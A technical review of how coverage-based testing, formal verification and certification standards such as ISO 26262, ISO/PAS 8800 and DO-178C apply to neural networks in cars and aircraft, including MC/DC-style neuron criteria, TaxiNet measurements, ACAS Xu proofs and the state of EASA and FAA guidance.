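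More elaborate searches do not always work better than random search. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, can learn to change a simulated scene so that the car fails. An earlier study had found that it worked better than random search when combined with a method for pursuing many goals at once. *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (2024) repeated that experiment and found that it did no better than random test generation, although a redesigned version did. These methods, like coverage-guided fuzzing, need to be compared with random search. Researchers are also still studying the difference between simulated and real driving, for example in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025).

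The steering networks in DeepTest, DeepRoad and the driving comparisons are end-to-end models that turn camera images directly into steering commands and control nothing else. Newer end-to-end models may also brake, accelerate and react to other traffic, so they have more ways to recover from an error or cause an accident. Results from lane-keeping networks, some obtained on an empty track, are weak evidence about these newer models.

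### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

Three standards divide up the safety of a car that uses a neural network:

- **ISO 26262** covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software.
- **ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise without any fault, for instance when a camera and its software work as designed but fail to recognise a pedestrian in fog.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** covers AI and supplements the other two.

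ISO 26262 grades each function from A to D according to how often a dangerous situation arises, how well the driver could control it and how severe the harm could be. Grade D calls for the most rigorous development and testing. The standard's software requirements include inspecting the code and measuring structural code coverage. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) conclude that these techniques do not apply to neural networks, whose behaviour depends on possibly hundreds of millions of weights. In Pei and colleagues' experiment, ten inputs ran every line of code, which illustrates the problem with code coverage.

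ISO/PAS 8800 fits AI into this process. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive an AI system's safety requirements from sources including a definition of its possible inputs, an analysis of how it could cause harm, and weaknesses found in use. Ordinary software around the network can stay under ISO 26262. In a case study in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 were enough for software that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors. A network that reads camera images would also need ISO 21448.

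ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 do not appear to require neuron coverage. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, so neither is likely to set a target for neuron coverage. Its short summary of ISO/PAS 8800 lists redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation as recommended measures but no form of neuron coverage, though the full standard may mention it. Testing with DeepTest's altered images would count as robustness testing, and retraining on them would be a form of data augmentation, whether or not coverage guided the search.

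A developer also has to decide how good the test results must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. It argues that no such targets exist for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and hand control back to the driver when necessary (level 3 automation). Without them, a developer can't judge whether a count of 6,339 errors or a coverage of 88% is good enough.

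### What developers do

According to Stocco and colleagues, companies usually record real driving, recreate it in simulators for large-scale testing, then test the car on private tracks and finally on public roads. This is mostly system-level testing, and it does not depend on measuring neurons.

The published uses of DeepTest and DeepRoad described here are academic. The researchers tested public networks, none from a production car, and do not report that a manufacturer used neuron coverage to decide whether a car was safe. Manufacturers may do so in internal tests, which they don't have to publish. Some researchers also work with industry. Ul Haq and colleagues, for example, chose a simulator that their industrial partner used.

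Borg and colleagues provide more direct evidence of what industry thought in the early years. Their project held monthly workshops with researchers and several Swedish companies, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, and also surveyed engineers elsewhere. The workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with how neural networks work. The project recommended testing the complete system in simulation and adding a "safety cage", a separate component that detects unsafe situations and can intervene. It also recommended that car makers learn from the aerospace industry.

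## What can these tests contribute to the approval of aircraft systems?

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software is sound. For the most critical software, it requires developers to measure a form of structural coverage called MC/DC. Researchers have therefore tried to build a counterpart for neural networks, but regulators, who began publishing plans for machine learning in 2020, have mostly asked for other evidence.

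### How ordinary airborne software gets approved

DO-178C grades software by the worst effect that its failure could have on the aircraft. Higher levels require more evidence, including stricter coverage.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
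| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Decision coverage requires every decision in the program to come out both true and false at least once.

Developers first write down what the software must do. They refine these requirements until a programmer can write code from them, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. They derive the tests from the requirements, then measure which code the tests ran.

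The developers have to explain any code that the tests missed. The tests for some requirement may be incomplete, or the code may do something necessary that nobody wrote down as a requirement. If the code serves no purpose, the developers normally remove it. Coverage helps them find these problems regardless of how well it predicts the number of faults, so the weak link between neuron coverage and faults alone would not rule out a similar use for neural networks.

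### MC/DC for "A and B"

Suppose an aircraft should reverse its engines' thrust only if it is on the ground (A) and the pilot has pulled a lever (B).

| Test | A: on the ground | B: lever pulled | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | false |
| 4 | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the decision on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B. These three tests achieve MC/DC, and test 4 is unnecessary.

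Decision coverage needs only tests 1 and 4. But both would still pass if the programmer had written "A or B" by mistake, and the thrust could then reverse in flight whenever the pilot pulled the lever. Test 2 would reveal the error.

A decision with n independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC usually needs only about n + 1 tests. Sun and colleagues give the example "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", which has three conditions and needs four tests instead of eight.

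### Why coverage means less for learned weights

Every input passes through the whole network, so a single test can reach 100% on the classical coverage measures, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for the aircraft manufacturers Leonardo and Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.

Neuron coverage avoids this problem but leaves a more basic one. In a presentation, Collins Aerospace (2023) pointed out that neurons and weights do not represent design choices that a developer could trace to specific requirements. If no test activates a neuron, the tests may lack some kind of image or the neuron may be useless, and the developer has no record of the neuron's purpose that would show which is true.

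Full coverage does not rule out unintended behaviour either, because training can put such behaviour into weights that every test uses. Aviation developers hope to find hidden functions by measuring coverage, but neuron coverage did not reveal one such function, the backdoor in Usman and colleagues' poisoned digit classifier.

The program that runs the network on the aircraft is ordinary software. Its developers can trace its code to requirements and measure its coverage under DO-178C, but neither step checks whether the weights are right.

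### Four criteria modelled on MC/DC

Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their criteria check whether the tests show each neuron affecting each neuron in the next layer.

Let u(n, x) be the weighted sum that neuron n computes for input x before applying ReLU. The neuron's sign is + if u(n, x) ≥ 0 and − otherwise. Take a neuron i in one layer and a neuron j in the next. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ achieve sign-sign coverage of the pair (i, j) if

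1. sign(i, x₁) ≠ sign(i, x₂),
2. sign(h, x₁) = sign(h, x₂) for every other neuron h in the same layer as i, and
3. sign(j, x₁) ≠ sign(j, x₂).

A suite's score is the share of pairs for which it contains two such inputs. The other three criteria replace one or both of the sign changes with a change in value.

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
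| Sign-sign | Changes sign | Keep their signs | Changes sign |
| Value-sign | Changes value, keeps its sign | Keep their signs | Changes sign |
| Sign-value | Changes sign | Keep their signs | Changes value, keeps its sign |
| Value-value | Changes value, keeps its sign | Keep their signs | Changes value, keeps its sign |

The tester decides how large a change in value must be to count. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's sum to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage.

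They also proved that sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage with a threshold of 0. A decision neuron changes sign only if it is positive for one of the two inputs, so a suite that covers every pair also activates every decision neuron. The coverage criteria for ordinary software can be ranked by strictness in a similar way.

The toy network described earlier shows how sign-sign coverage works. Its first hidden layer has three neurons with the weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1). Sun and colleagues use the same network and give the first neuron of the second hidden layer the weights (2, −7, 1). The two inputs are (0.1, 0) and (0, −1).

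| Neuron | Sum for (0.1, 0) | Sum for (0, −1) | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, neuron 1 | 0.4 | −1 | Changes |
| First layer, neuron 2 | 0 | 2 | Stays + |
| First layer, neuron 3 | −0.1 | −1 | Stays − |
| Second layer, neuron 1 | 0.8 | −14 | Changes |

In the first layer, only neuron 1 changes sign. The decision neuron also changes sign, so the two inputs cover this pair. Sun and colleagues take such a result as evidence that the condition neuron independently affects the decision neuron.

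Their own example shows that this does not follow. The −14 comes entirely from neuron 2, which has a weight of −7 and whose activation rose from 0 to 2. If neuron 1 had switched off and nothing else had changed, the decision neuron's sum would have been 0, which still counts as positive. Ordinary MC/DC does not have this problem when the other conditions stay fixed, because a condition that stays true has not changed, whereas a neuron's value can change a great deal while its sign stays the same.

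### Finding the pairs of inputs

Two random images rarely differ in the sign of just one neuron in a layer, so Sun and colleagues had to construct suitable pairs. For small networks, they used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. This works because a ReLU network becomes linear once the tester fixes which neurons are on and which are off, leaving only additions and multiplications by known weights.

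In the toy network, suppose the tester starts from x₁ = (0.1, 0) and looks for x₂ = (a, b). The requirements for the first layer are

4a + b < 0, −2b ≥ 0 and −a + b < 0.

Only neuron 2 is then on, so the decision neuron's sum is −7 · (−2b) = 14b, which must also be negative. Linear programming finds the nearest input that satisfies all four conditions, where distance is the largest change to any one number. The smallest possible change is just over 0.08, which gives an x₂ of about (0.02, −0.08). This is much closer to x₁ than the (0, −1) in the table.

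For three networks that classify digits, with 182 to 378 hidden neurons, each such calculation took between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds on a laptop. If no solution exists for one starting image and its pattern of active neurons, the tester can try another image.

Larger networks would make the linear programs too slow, so Sun and colleagues also developed a search that follows the gradient. It creates x₂ by applying FGSM to x₁. If this also changes the sign of other neurons in the condition layer, the search moves x₂ back towards x₁. If the chosen pair of neurons has not yet changed, it moves x₂ further away. The search may fail to find a suitable pair of inputs even when one exists.

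### How well the criteria worked

Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten digit classifiers, each at least 97% accurate.

| Criterion | Coverage reached | Adversarial examples among the test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

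They take the adversarial examples as a sign that the criteria help find bugs. But they used linear programming to search for the nearest input that changes the network's internal state, which is already much like an adversarial attack. They did not run a similar search without the coverage requirement, so the experiment does not show how many of the adversarial examples were due to the criteria.

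The number of pairs of neurons in adjacent layers is the main obstacle to using the criteria on large networks. The smallest network had hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which form 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs. Two adjacent layers of 10,000 neurons each would form 100 million.

One shortcut is to check only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights for each decision neuron. On the ten digit classifiers, this gave similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples. For VGG16, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, Sun and colleagues grouped neurons and sampled 2,000 pairs of groups. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial, depending on group size. The search can therefore run on a large network, but a random sample of pairs cannot establish the complete coverage that MC/DC requires of a program.

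### Measurements on an aircraft network

TaxiNet is a network that uses camera images of a runway to estimate how far the aircraft's nose is from the centre line and the aircraft's angle to that line. Usman and colleagues, some of them at NASA's Ames Research Center, tested a small version that reads 8-by-16-pixel images. They used DNNCov, their tool that measures neuron coverage, most of the DeepGauge criteria and the four MC/DC variants. The table shows the coverage achieved by TaxiNet's test set of 7,386 simulated images.

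| Criterion | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0) | 67.65% |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 10) | 62.35% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2.01% |
| Sign-sign | 27.60% |
| Sign-value | 28.65% |
| Value-sign | 41.67% |
| Value-value | 46.88% |

Usman and colleagues conclude that the test set may not have exercised the network enough, possibly because a simulator produced the images. This is plausible, but training also sometimes leaves a network with neurons that no realistic input activates. The scores fit a network with 34 neurons and 192 pairs, in which case 11 neurons stayed inactive for all 7,386 images. If no realistic input activates those neurons, more test images would not raise neuron coverage much.

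It would also change what the other scores mean. If the 11 neurons were also inactive throughout training, they have no range to divide into sections. The tests would then have reached about 92% of the sections of the remaining neurons, which suggests a fairly thorough test set.

Usman and colleagues mention the same ambiguity in another network, where a neuron either does nothing useful or needs better tests. A developer of ordinary airborne software could look up the requirement behind an unused piece of code. For TaxiNet, a partial substitute would be to run the 51,462 training images through the network and check whether the same neurons stay inactive.

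The MC/DC variants did not help find the backdoor in the poisoned digit classifier. As the share of poisoned images rose from 0% to 10%, sign-sign coverage stayed at 0% and value-value coverage at 100%, while coverage for the other two variants fell slightly. Sign-sign coverage also stayed at 0% when the number of different digits in a suite rose from one to ten. It probably never rose because Usman and colleagues treated whole groups of neurons as single conditions to keep the number of pairs manageable. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, every neuron in a group must then change sign at once.

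### Proof instead of testing for collision avoidance

For some aircraft networks, developers can prove properties that they would otherwise have to test. The best-known example is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. The system's designers had computed the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in tables of about two gigabytes. Researchers trained the networks to give nearly the same advice using less than three megabytes.

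Each network has only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five kinds of advice, which are to do nothing or to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. Since every input has a physical meaning, engineers can state requirements as ranges of numbers. For example, the network must never score "do nothing" as the best advice when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast.

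In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten such properties with Reluplex, a verifier they developed. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a common algorithm for linear programming. It first lets some neurons break the ReLU rule, then corrects them one at a time. It considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only if a neuron still breaks the rule after repeated corrections, so it avoids going through every combination. Reluplex proved the property above for every network to which it applied. For another property, it found a counterexample, an input for which one network gives advice that the property forbids.

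A tester could also check these networks very thoroughly, since twenty values for each of the five inputs make 3.2 million combinations, which a computer can run quickly. But only a proof can rule out bad advice between the tested values, and a proof covers only the properties that somebody has written down.

This approach is much harder to apply to camera images. Even if each of the 128 pixels in the small version of TaxiNet could only be black or white, there would be about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible images. More importantly, engineers do not know how to express "any image taken two metres left of the centre line" as limits on pixel values. Proofs about image networks therefore usually cover small changes to a particular image.

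Network size is less of an obstacle to verification than it used to be. Sun and colleagues wrote that verifiers based on constraint solving typically handled only a few hundred hidden neurons, but the 2026 verification competition included networks with millions of parameters. However, developers must still be able to state the property they want a verifier to prove.

### The state of the aviation guidance

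The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing general rules before it approves many systems, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. The two main industry standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which both regulators could accept, as they already accept DO-178C.

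| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025; detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; target publication date 31 December 2026 |
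| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | Published in 2024; sets principles, not detailed rules |

EASA's paper for a conference of aviation authorities (2026) describes Issue 3 as a step towards future rules. When it released the draft, EASA (2026) said the new issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a person present. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In September, Ryan wrote in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

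The joint standard has taken longer than planned. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives the later date and lists supporting material for June 2027.

The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. This excludes systems such as NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which combines training before use with learning in operation, according to *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019). The standard will also cover nothing above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, too, will initially accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B.

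Under these limits, a counterpart of MC/DC for neural networks would have little use. DO-178C requires MC/DC only at level A, where neither the draft standard nor EASA's initial policy allows a neural network. At level C, it requires only statement coverage, which is easy to achieve for the code that runs a network.

### What the guidance asks for instead

EASA's main requirement is what it calls learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new and difficult inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the objectives in detail, and their account includes no criterion based on neurons.

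Developers must define the network's operating conditions, called its operational design domain, and show that their data are complete, correct and representative of that domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls this domain crucial to the developer's argument because it also guides which data to collect. Coverage here means how fully the data represent the possible operating conditions, such as weather, runways and times of day.

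**Generalisation.** EASA asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the network may do on new data. A simple limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a network makes a share ê of errors on n independent test images, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ its true error rate e satisfies

e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. A network that misclassifies 1% of the test images would have a true error rate of at most about 2.2%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the test images are a random sample of the images the network will process in use and the developer did not use them in training. Tests from DeepXplore or a fuzzer cannot provide this evidence, because those tools are designed to find failures.

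Developers must examine the network's robustness to small changes, noise and adverse conditions. Adversarial attacks and DeepTest's altered images suit this purpose well, provided the altered images are valid. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring automated test generation as possible evidence, along with formal methods and monitors that check the network in operation.

Once deployed, a network often runs on different hardware from the computers that trained it, perhaps with less precise numbers. EASA requires evidence that converting the network for this hardware has not made it worse. TensorFuzz suits this task because it can search for inputs on which the converted network disagrees with the original.

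The FAA, by contrast, is concerned that the joint standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It expects developers to set requirements for measurable properties, including the expected error, the confidence in that estimate, the sensitivity to changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. A gradient-based search could help assess sensitivity by finding small input changes that strongly affect the output. Criteria that measure coverage of input features could help reveal missing data, within the limits of what their autoencoder has learned.

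Methods for meeting these requirements are still under development. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* reports on a two-year project that compared ways to check whether data are complete and representative, and to handle rare cases. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues tried out an approach called Overarching Properties on a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. In this approach, developers argue that the system has three general properties, rather than following a fixed list of activities. One of these properties, innocuity, requires that any part not needed for the system's intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety. This serves the purpose of structural coverage without requiring a coverage score, but developers still need a way to show innocuity for learned weights.

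### Has an approved system relied on neuron coverage?

There appears to be no published case of these tests being used in the approval of an aircraft system. The best-documented application is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA agreed on how to show that the network meets the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved document called an issue paper.

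Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, list what the company submitted: descriptions of the network's design and operating conditions, descriptions of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The list includes no neuron-level coverage. The function is also easier to test because the original algorithm can presumably provide the right answer for any input, so people do not need to label the tests.

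Approvals in Europe are harder to trace. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first ones by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway overrun warning systems as likely candidates, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reports the certification of an overrun warning system. Such systems do not necessarily use machine learning, so this certification alone does not show that EASA has approved a neural network.

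The Collins case is also only weak evidence of what regulators think of neuron coverage. The altitude function is at level D, where DO-178C does not require structural coverage even for ordinary software. An approval at level C would be more informative, because developers would have to show what replaces statement coverage as a check for untested or unintended behaviour.
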